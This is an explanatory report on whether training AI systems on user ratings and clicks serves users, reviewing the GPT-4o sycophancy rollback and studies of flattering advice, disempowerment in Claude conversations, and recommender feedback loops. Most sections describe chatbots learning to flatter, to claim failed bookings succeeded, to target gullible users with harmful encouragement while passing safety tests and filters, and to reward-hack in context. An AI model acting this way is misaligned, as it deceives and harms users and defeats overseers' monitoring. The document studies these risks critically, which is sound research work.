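| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

An operator that sees sessions grow from 5 videos to 9 or 10 can't tell from their length whether it has doubled the value of a visit or destroyed most of it. In the last row, a visit leaves the user worse off than not visiting. The user can foresee this through System 2, and so stops coming. As p rises, sessions get longer until p passes about 0.83, and then they stop. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

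Counting visits, which helped Bing, would help less here. In the third row the user has lost four fifths of the original value but still visits, because a value of 1 is better than staying away. The operator would see visits drop only once the value had fallen below zero. Real people also open apps out of habit, which would make the visit a system 1 decision as well.

The model shows that long sessions can mean unhappy users, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that plenty of content resembles salad, and that what appeals to system 1 may also suit system 2. They suggest that operators collect even a small amount of other evidence to tell the two kinds of content apart. Autoplay, for instance, might be harmless with some videos but keep users watching others for longer than they want to. Treating system 2 as the real user is also open to dispute. Somebody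 who laughs at silly videos for an hour and feels guilty afterwards may have had a good evening and no reason to feel guilty.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests that operators still have to guess what users value, as they do with clicks, even when chatbot users can say what they think of a reply. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

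OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

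OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against good results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

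OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is weaker evidence about training on thumbs ratings than it first appears, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report their effects separately. OpenAI says, for example, that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The A/B test is more telling, because users tried the faulty model and the results favoured it. But the test was a poor check on the training, since both relied partly on thumbs ratings. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it recognised the problem. Apparently, feedback from all users helped when people read it looking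 for trouble, although average scores from a small test had not.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would change how it collected feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let personality faults block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

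These measures limit the influence of ratings but still use them. OpenAI still calls thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The plan to reward long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but like other long-term objectives, it could also reward the model for making users dependent on constant agreement.

### Ratings of flattering advice

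OpenAI published no figures on how much users liked the sycophantic version. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of preference in experiments. They first gave 11 widely used models personal questions like those people ask online, and found that the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

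In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version to affirm what users had done and another to disapprove. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about half a point higher and were more inclined to use it again. A policy trained on either ratings or return visits would therefore learn to affirm users.

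It is less certain that the affirming chatbot served these 800 people worse. Nobody established who had been at fault in their quarrels, and a chatbot that always disapproves would give bad advice to someone whose partner had lied to them. The other two experiments are clearer because their 1,605 participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had already judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel. Flattering replies had larger effects on their judgment, but these participants had less at stake because the quarrels weren't their own.

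The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. The distinction hardly matters to an operator, because a model trained on the ratings would avoid criticism either way.

Participants often described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair", which helps explain why their ratings didn't reveal the problem. People ask for advice partly to learn how the situation looks from outside, but the affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. In an experiment that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) added after the first version of their paper, participants who believed a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who believed an AI had, but the reply influenced both groups about equally.

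### When people regret what they approved

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern among real users of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work. They used language models to search 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the chatbot will lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgments that aren't their own, or act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

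The researchers then analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up in risky conversations with the average, and did the same for a much smaller number of conversations in which the user's words suggested that the harm had happened.

| | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
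| Value judgments that aren't the user's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

In some of the conversations about actions, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back with remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". In conversations about false beliefs, users had often accepted a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. Some thanked it, and most never expressed doubt. Ratings thus reflected the harm when users had noticed it, but when they hadn't, thumbs-up ratings expressed gratitude for responses that had misled them.

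Part of this pattern arises because the researchers identified harm from what users wrote in the same conversation. Regret was one of the main signs, so these users' low ratings are unsurprising. The higher ratings for risky conversations are also only a correlation. People in distress may be grateful for any patient reply, including a better one than Claude gave. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subjects of conversation, so a few emotional topics are less likely to explain it.

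They also tested whether a reward model would favor disempowering answers. They used one of Anthropic's reward models, which score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts. They had written the prompts with Claude's help to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing from more replies neither increased nor reduced the share of such answers by much. This reward model was therefore less biased toward them than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did not protect users from them. The result is rough, because the language model that graded the answers sometimes graded very similar replies differently.

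### Which tasks let users check the result

Several of these findings support the use of feedback. Thumbs-down ratings point to real faults, users who regret a message say so, and Twitter's users slightly preferred what the ranking chose for them. Feedback tracks value best when people learn the result before they react, as programmers do when bad code crashes. Someone who asked for a shorter version of an email can check whether it is shorter and keeps their meaning. With a joke or a song, the user's reaction is much of the value, though Kleinberg and colleagues would add that this may not hold for the fiftieth song of the night.

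Feedback is less reliable when users give it before they know the result, as when they book a hotel room or draft a message to an angry relative. In these cases the operator can ask for feedback later. Airbnb counts trips that end in a five-star rating, and a chatbot could ask after a week whether the user sent the message and how it went. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots check in with users from time to time, as people do in close relationships.

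The hardest cases are those where the user never learns the result. People ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or a legal right because they don't know the answer, so they can judge whether the reply is clear, but not always whether it is true. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice and quarrels with a friend doesn't find out what would have happened if they had apologized. Surveying users later wouldn't help much, since they would be no better informed.

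One response would be to trust complaints more than praise. A thumbs-down usually means the user noticed a problem, whereas a thumbs-up can mean that there was no problem or that the user missed it. But people also complain about replies that are correct but unwelcome. Cheng and colleagues' participants, for example, might have complained about a chatbot that took the other person's side. An agent trained only to avoid complaints could still succeed by hiding its mistakes and never disagreeing with users.

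### What would settle the question

Most of this evidence covers short periods. Milli and colleagues examined each feed at a single moment, and Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after one conversation without following up on the quarrel. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. However, an operator can't tell from those results whether a different reward would have done better.

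A more direct test would randomly assign people to use one of two agents for several months, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on judgments that users gave weeks later. At the end, the researchers would show participants a sample of their agent's recommendations and advice and ask whether they were still glad of them. The researchers would have to include people who had stopped using the agent, since the unhappiest users would be the most likely to quit.

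Later judgments wouldn't be enough, because the agent could have changed how the user judges. The users who took up conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement would probably still approve of those conversations. The researchers would also need outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion of the agent, such as whether the code was still in use, whether the two friends were speaking again, or whether other guests had found the hotel quiet.

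Such a study would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.06 standard deviations in the Twitter audit, researchers would need about 4,400 answers for each version if each person gets only one version. If only 5% of people answer a survey after three months, the researchers would have to enrol about 88,000 people for each version, which a large platform could do easily but a university could not. Running the experiment for longer would not make up for having too few people. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the margin of error around an effect didn't shrink as an experiment went on.

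The answer would probably differ by task, so a good result for coding agents would be weak evidence about relationship advice. As a much cheaper first step, an operator could ask a random sample of users, a month after they gave a thumbs-up, whether they would still give it. If almost all of them would, immediate ratings would be a reasonable reward for tasks whose results people see within the month. The survey would still miss any mistakes users hadn't discovered.

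## Whether language models learn to manipulate the users who rate them

Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering advice more highly, but they had set up the chatbot to flatter, so their experiments didn't test whether a chatbot would learn to flatter or deceive people from ratings alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones they used, but later studies still build on their experiments.

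### Four kinds of conversation

In each round of training, the chatbot held thousands of conversations. Another model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. Training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like the thumbs-up ones and less likely to give replies like the thumbs-down ones. The updated chatbot then started the next round, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

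The conversations took place in four settings, with 28 variants on topics such as gambling, theft and flight booking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening prompts for them.

| Setting | Variants | Opening prompts | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user describes a problem such as drinking | 12 | 76,800 | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking help: the user wants a ticket, room or table | 4 | 12,800 | Hide failed bookings or talk users out of booking |
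| Action advice: the user is unsure about trying something risky | 8 | 25,600 | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | Agree with the user, however extreme the view |

Before training, the chatbot's replies were almost entirely harmless, except for some of its action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

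The political result is the least surprising. Llama agreed with users from the start, so this setting shows only that feedback can strengthen sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences or is already present before it.

### The booking assistant

In the booking setting, the chatbot calls a booking tool that always returns an error the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had gone through. At other times it cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It also sometimes acted as if it hadn't tried to book yet and asked for more details.

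All three tactics let the model avoid a bad rating. A user who believes the lie is pleased, and one who drops the plan has no failed booking to complain about. Asking for more details can delay the bad news until after the user's last rating.

In this setting, a sceptical traveller is as easy to mislead as a gullible one if only the agent can see what the tool returned. That makes the result more relevant to search and shopping agents than the therapy conversations are. For example, the hotel agent could falsely claim to have booked a quiet room and get a thumbs-up before the user checks in and finds out.

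Real booking tools usually work, and Williams and colleagues concede that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. But the incentive to lie would remain even if the tool worked 98% of the time. The agent sees which bookings failed, so it could report the successful ones honestly and lie about the rest. With fewer failures to learn from, it would probably take longer to learn to lie.

A flaw in the prompts may matter more. In one published example, the error message included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. A chatbot that talks the user out of buying tickets is following that instruction. The instruction was also there before training, so it can't by itself explain why the behaviour increased, but it may have made this tactic easier to learn.

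### Finding two users in a hundred

In these first runs, all the simulated users were gameable, meaning that harmful or deceptive replies could get positive feedback from them. Many real people who ask for help with drinking or anger would rate an uncomfortable truth higher than such a reply. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mix of gameable and other users. The chatbot's notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

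In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users and to treat the others appropriately, even when only 2% of users were gameable. In an online post with the same title, the researchers add that the share of gameable users barely affected how harmfully the chatbot treated those users. To illustrate the targeting, they gave the trained chatbot the same message twice, from a man who had shouted at his kitchen staff and his wife, but changed the notes about him. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and his wife and told him to assert his dominance.

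To see why targeting pays, suppose users give these average ratings:

| | Other users | Gameable users |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 8 | 5 |
| Reply that encourages the harmful behaviour | 3 | 9 |

If 2% of users are gameable, the chatbot's average rating under three policies is:

honest with everyone = 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 5 = 7.94

encouraging with everyone = 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 9 = 3.12

encouraging only with gameable users = 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

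If the chatbot had to treat all users alike, encouraging everyone would greatly lower its ratings, so the gameable minority would be protected too. Encouragement would increase its reward only if more than five ninths of users were gameable. But once the chatbot can tell users apart, it can behave well with the 98% without losing any reward from the other 2%. Targeting gameable users then increases its reward however few they are. In this example, targeting raises the average rating by only 0.08 points, so an operator watching the average would hardly notice.

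A small group can still supply plenty of training data. The researchers argue in their post that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data, just as a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If a service had a million rated conversations a month, a group making up 2% of users would supply 20,000 of them. Training only on the best and worst conversations can also increase the group's influence. If all the group's conversations were in the best-rated sixteenth, 2% of users would supply 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

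But targeting also requires a reliable clue, and a note calling the user gullible almost labels them as gameable. Williams and colleagues tested weaker clues on a population in which half the users were gameable. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster with this clue than with the gullible label, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more cautious. When the opening messages differed only subtly, the chatbot had difficulty telling users apart in one exchange but could do so in two. When the opening messages were identical and only follow-up messages could distinguish users, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with others.

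That last level of accuracy wouldn't be enough for targeting to raise the chatbot's total rating if only 2% of users were gameable. Out of 1,000 users, the chatbot would give harmful replies to 15 of the 20 gameable ones and to 196 of the other 980. With the ratings in the example, it would gain 60 points from the first group and lose 980 from the second. Training would push it to be more selective, and Williams and colleagues expect its error rates to change with the share of gameable users. Starting from 2%, a clue would have to be about 61 times as common among gameable users as among others before acting on it raised the total rating. A single message will rarely contain such a clue, but a stored profile or a year of conversations might. The memory that lets a hotel agent remember a traveller's price limit could also make targeting easier.

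Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed these changes. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users got the same scores as the original model, probably because the test questions contained no sign that the person asking was gameable. In the comments on their post, the researchers say an operator could repeat such tests with each user's stored notes in the prompt, which would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

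Reading the chatbot's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained version to reason before replying, it occasionally wrote openly about exploiting the user's weaknesses, but far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, the prompt included a warning that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and the chatbot concluded that the doctors were wrong. The researchers had never trained it on its reasoning, so rewarding its replies was enough to distort the reasoning too.

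### Why safety data and filtering did not work

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed safety examples into every round of training, using public collections of replies that people had compared for harmfulness. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings. But the trained models scored better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so an operator who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

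They also had an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in some runs they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway. Suppose the judge scores replies for harm from 1 to 5 and removes everything above 2. If users prefer replies that score 2 to those that score 1, the chatbot still learns from the remaining data that more encouragement earns more approval. The next version then produces replies that score 3 or 4. The judge removes those, but the chatbot keeps learning the same thing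 from the replies that remain. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually rejected almost every conversation.

Removing every harmful example from the training data may not be enough if users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies. An operator would also have to correct for that preference, for example by giving lower rewards to more harmful replies. The experiment also suggests a warning sign, since a judge rejecting more conversations each round is evidence that the policy is getting worse. The same judge could block harmful therapy replies before users see them, though by the end of the experiment it would have blocked almost all of the chatbot's therapy replies.

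In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to recognise the harm. For booking, the researchers let the judge see the tool's errors and told it that users could not see them and that hiding an error was deceptive. Filtering with this judge stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but was worried about having to read subtitles. Without the filter, the trained chatbot invented details of a $50 pass. With the filter, it agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first.

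That advice might be sensible if the tool had worked, and it may contain no false statements. A judge would have to ask why the chatbot gave it just after a booking had failed. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) extends research on deception to distorted and coercive persuasion, which a check for false statements could also miss.

### Reward hacking without training

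A model can also exploit feedback without any change to its weights if it sees the results of its earlier attempts and tries to improve on them. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. In one form, output refinement, the feedback changes what the agent writes. Suppose an agent promotes hotels on social media and sees how many replies each post receives. If exaggerated posts get more, the agent may exaggerate a little more with each revision. Feedback can also change how the agent goes about the task, which is called policy refinement. If a booking tool rejects a room because it costs more than the user's limit, the agent might raise the limit on its own and try again.

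*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied reward hacking in essay editing. One model repeatedly revised an essay to get a better score from a second model, which stood in for a reader. The judge's scores could diverge from readers' preferences. GPT-4 showed less reward hacking than the older GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5, reward hacking also decreased when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the essay's history. A judge that has seen every revision may score the latest draft more generously than one that sees only that draft, so an operator could use a new judge for each draft.

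The problem persists in stronger models. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test results for their code, and even the latest models often changed the code to satisfy the faulty tests. In both papers the feedback came from a model or a test, so neither shows what happens when an agent revises its work in response to real users. In-context hacking should be easier to undo than a trained habit, because an operator can delete the history that caused it. But if the agent has saved what it learned in its long-term notes, the operator has to find and delete those too.

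### Winning customers, voters and readers

The simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful advice almost by design. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a more ordinary goal, writing messages that an audience prefers. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. They instructed the models to be truthful.

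El and Zou had the model write two messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and chose one. The model was then trained to write more messages like the one the majority chose. In a second method, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked each message against the source for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback.

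| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

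The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts. In one published example, a trained model's post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source gave the toll as at least 78. A trained model's sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. But Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training, even though they won more often.

El and Zou summarise these results in percentages that sound more dramatic than the figures in their table. "188.6% more disinformation" means about three extra misleading posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised deception by 5.7%, and the one that raised deception by 14.0% raised sales by 5.9 points. The 14.0% rise is about three extra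 misleading pitches in a thousand. When El and Zou repeated the check on the untrained model, its rate of misleading pitches ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so a rise this small could be measurement noise.

Deception also can't explain most of the models' success. Qwen's extra misleading posts were about 3% of the total. Even if each had won every comparison, when an honest post would have won half, they would have added only about 1.6 points to a gain of 7.5, so most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing. False claims may be a side effect of livelier, more specific messages. That would be less worrying than a learned strategy of deception, but the claims could still mislead thousands of people on a large platform.

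El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. The models again won more often, and misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased. But on average, false claims in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The amount of harm therefore depends a good deal on who gives the feedback.

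El and Zou also tested one of the trained models with real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to the 55.9% from the simulated customers, so the gain in appeal carried over to people. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't receive the product, so they couldn't penalise a false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented details, which could reduce the harm.

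### Larger models and real users

Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, which bears on the objection that the models in all this work were small. They attribute the harm to the feedback rather than the training method, so they expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, examined the effect of model size more closely in 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each of the therapy, advice and political settings, they made half of the users gameable and measured how much more harmfully a model treated those users than the others. Larger models targeted gameable users less in the therapy setting, with a rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84 (on a scale from −1 to 1), but more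 in the advice and political settings, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced part of this reversal to the prompts. The therapy prompt gave the model the role of a therapist and explicitly described some users as vulnerable. Larger models seem to respond to such information with more care. In the advice setting, the only cue was the user's writing style, such as an approval-seeking tone, and larger models were better at detecting and exploiting it. When the researchers added the therapist role and explicit descriptions to the advice setting and removed the differences in writing style, the correlation between model size and harm moved close to the one for therapy.

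Safety training made a difference too. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it learned to exploit gameable therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no such harm. The training method may also have limited the harm. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies from the same model for each prompt, so training could strengthen only behaviour that the model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the most extreme conversations from a large pool, so even a rare harmful reply could become a training example. The 2024 results may therefore overstate the risk for a safety-trained model under less selective training, at least in the therapy setting.

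However, models that gave harmless replies at the start could still become harmful. Three of the Qwen models initially treated the two kinds of user the same, but the 4-billion-parameter one became more harmful towards gameable users than the two smallest models in its family. The study also doesn't settle the question for current systems, because its models were mostly older than the 2024 Llama model and far smaller than those companies now deploy.

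The more serious objection is that researchers built the simulated users to be gameable. Williams and colleagues reply that these users need to resemble only a small minority of real people, since the chatbot can learn to target 2% of users. They point out that people like to hear agreement, often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and can't see everything an agent does. Some may reward harmful replies on purpose. The reply shows convincingly that gameable users exist, and Cheng and colleagues' participants did prefer a chatbot that took their side. But it doesn't show how far real users would let a chatbot go. Someone who likes to hear that one drink won't hurt might be alarmed if the chatbot enthusiastically praised a week of drinking, and a thumbs-down at that point would limit what the chatbot learned.

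The feedback rule in the advice setting is harder to defend because simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic. They suggest that a chatbot could learn to encourage only the users who are likely to enjoy the action at first, but they tested mixed populations only in the therapy setting. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does, and their experiments support that narrower claim.

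Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would be expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading annotators about factual and coding questions. They argue that users should be easier to manipulate than annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This evidence is only suggestive, since companion apps may attract more vulnerable people.

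### A test with real bookings

A travel site could run a safer test than one involving drugs or violence. It would assign each traveller at random to one of two copies of a current model. One copy would learn from ratings given immediately after the agent's reply, and the other from ratings given after the site had shown the true status of the booking outside the chat. Travellers in the first group would also see the true status right after rating, so nobody would set off without a room.

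After each round of training, researchers could check the agent's claims against the site's records of which bookings had failed. They could also count how often people dropped their plans after a failure they hadn't seen, to detect whether the agent had learned to discourage them. If false confirmations increased only in the agent trained on immediate ratings, the likely cause would be that users had rated replies before they could check them.

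If an untrained agent falsely confirmed 1% of failed bookings, researchers would need about 2,300 failed bookings for each version, untrained and trained, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. If one booking in fifty fails, that means about 115,000 bookings for each version, or nearly 6 million to detect the same rise within a group that makes up 2% of travellers. A large travel site could run a test of this size, and it could look first at travellers whose stored profiles suggest that they rarely check confirmations. If the agent falsely confirmed failed bookings more often for them than for other travellers, and the gap widened during training, it would have learned to target real users.

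## Whether recommendations spoil the data they learn from

A traveller can react only to the hotels that the agent shows. Those reactions are logged, and the next version of the agent learns from the log which hotels to show. This feedback loop can go wrong even if nobody manipulates users or deliberately gives false feedback.

Suppose a system chooses between two items, A and B, and users would click either one 10% of the time. It shows each item ten times. By luck, A gets two clicks and B gets none, so the system estimates a click rate of 20% for A and 0% for B. From then on, it always shows the item with the higher estimate. A's estimate soon falls towards 10%, but it can't reach zero because A already has two clicks. The system therefore never shows B again, and its estimate for B stays at 0%.

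Such bad luck is common. An item with a 10% click rate gets no clicks in ten showings about 35% of the time. Good luck does less damage, because the system keeps showing a lucky item until its estimate comes down. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that this asymmetry makes the estimates too low on average. More traffic doesn't help, since after a million recommendations the log still contains only ten showings of B. Correcting for position bias doesn't help either, because B has no clicks to weight.

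Users lose nothing in this example, since A is as good as B. But if B's true click rate were 15%, it would still get no clicks in ten showings about 20% of the time, and the system would then get five fewer clicks per hundred showings. Researchers call a system "greedy" if it always chooses the current leader. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), greedy systems typically have some chance of getting stuck like this when they choose among separate options.

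A large catalogue reduces the harm to users. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that when many options are nearly as good as the best one, a greedy system quickly settles on one of them, while a more careful system is still testing options. A traveller choosing among ten thousand hotels may not notice if the system stops recommending a good one after unlucky early feedback, but that hotel's owner still loses bookings.

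### What exploration costs

The usual fix is exploration, which means showing some items that the system doesn't currently rate highest, to learn about them. Suppose the system shows B at random 5% of the time. Over the next 10,000 showings, B appears about 500 times and gets about 50 clicks, which raises its estimated click rate to 9.8%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

This loses no clicks if the items are equally good. If B's true click rate were 5%, the 500 showings would lose about 25 clicks out of 1,000. If it were 15%, the system would detect that B is better and switch to it, gaining almost 48 clicks per thousand showings even if it kept showing A 5% of the time.

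Exploration also reduced engagement only slightly in a live system. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a test that explored roughly ten million recent videos, divided into ten slices. Engineers gave one slice to 6% of users. Overall engagement fell by 0.05%, while the number of videos in circulation grew.

*PIE* (2023) separates any harm from showing unfamiliar videos from the value of the data they produce. A measure of users' connections with creators rose by 0.55% when the system showed such videos without learning from the reactions, and by 3.5% when it also learned from them. In another group, the system learned from this data but showed no unfamiliar videos, and three of four measures didn't change. Showing unfamiliar videos therefore did no net harm on the connections measure, though that measure probably favours them.

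### Simulated users who become more alike

A system that keeps learning from its own choices might also push different users towards the same items. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) tested this on communities of 100 simulated users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item based on their own taste and the item's rank. The study compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

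They measured how similar two users' choices were:

overlap = items both users chose ÷ items either user chose

If two users each chose ten items and five were the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often like the same things. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each result with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When they trained the recommenders only once, overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained them at every step, all four pushed overlap above that level without a matching gain in value to users. Users who got less value also tended to make choices more like their nearest neighbour's.

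The ranking strongly influenced what these simulated users chose. In the main version, the tenth item on the list had to be about 6.3 times as appealing as the first before a user would choose it. Chaney and colleagues report similar results with other rules, but the logged choices of users like these reflect the ranking more than their tastes. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for earlier recommendations raised value and reduced overlap.

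Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let users' tastes change as well. They call a loop degenerate if a user's interest in some items moves ever further from where it began. A simplified version of one of their models shows when this happens:

interest after a showing = (1 + k) × interest before it

If each showing raises interest by 10% (k = 0.1), an interest of 1 grows to 6.7 after 20 showings. If each showing lowers it by 10% (k = −0.1), it shrinks to 0.12. Interest therefore keeps growing when exposure strengthens it, but not when people gradually tire of what they see. If exposure strengthens interest, the recommender controls only how fast it grows, unless it stops showing the item.

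Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at a time and whose interests changed with their clicks. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests changed them faster than two algorithms that had to explore, and random recommendations changed them most slowly. Better predictions can therefore make the feedback loop worse, because the system keeps choosing items whose appeal is already growing. A little noise made the recommender with perfect knowledge change interests even faster, by helping it find items whose appeal grew faster, but larger amounts slowed the change. The best remedies were continual exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that no item had to appear indefinitely.

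More recent simulations use real purchase and listening records. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm, and varied how often simulated users followed recommendations. By the end, users who had followed recommendations more often could have a wider range of purchases or artists than those who had followed them less. But each user's own range narrowed over time with every recommender the researchers tested.

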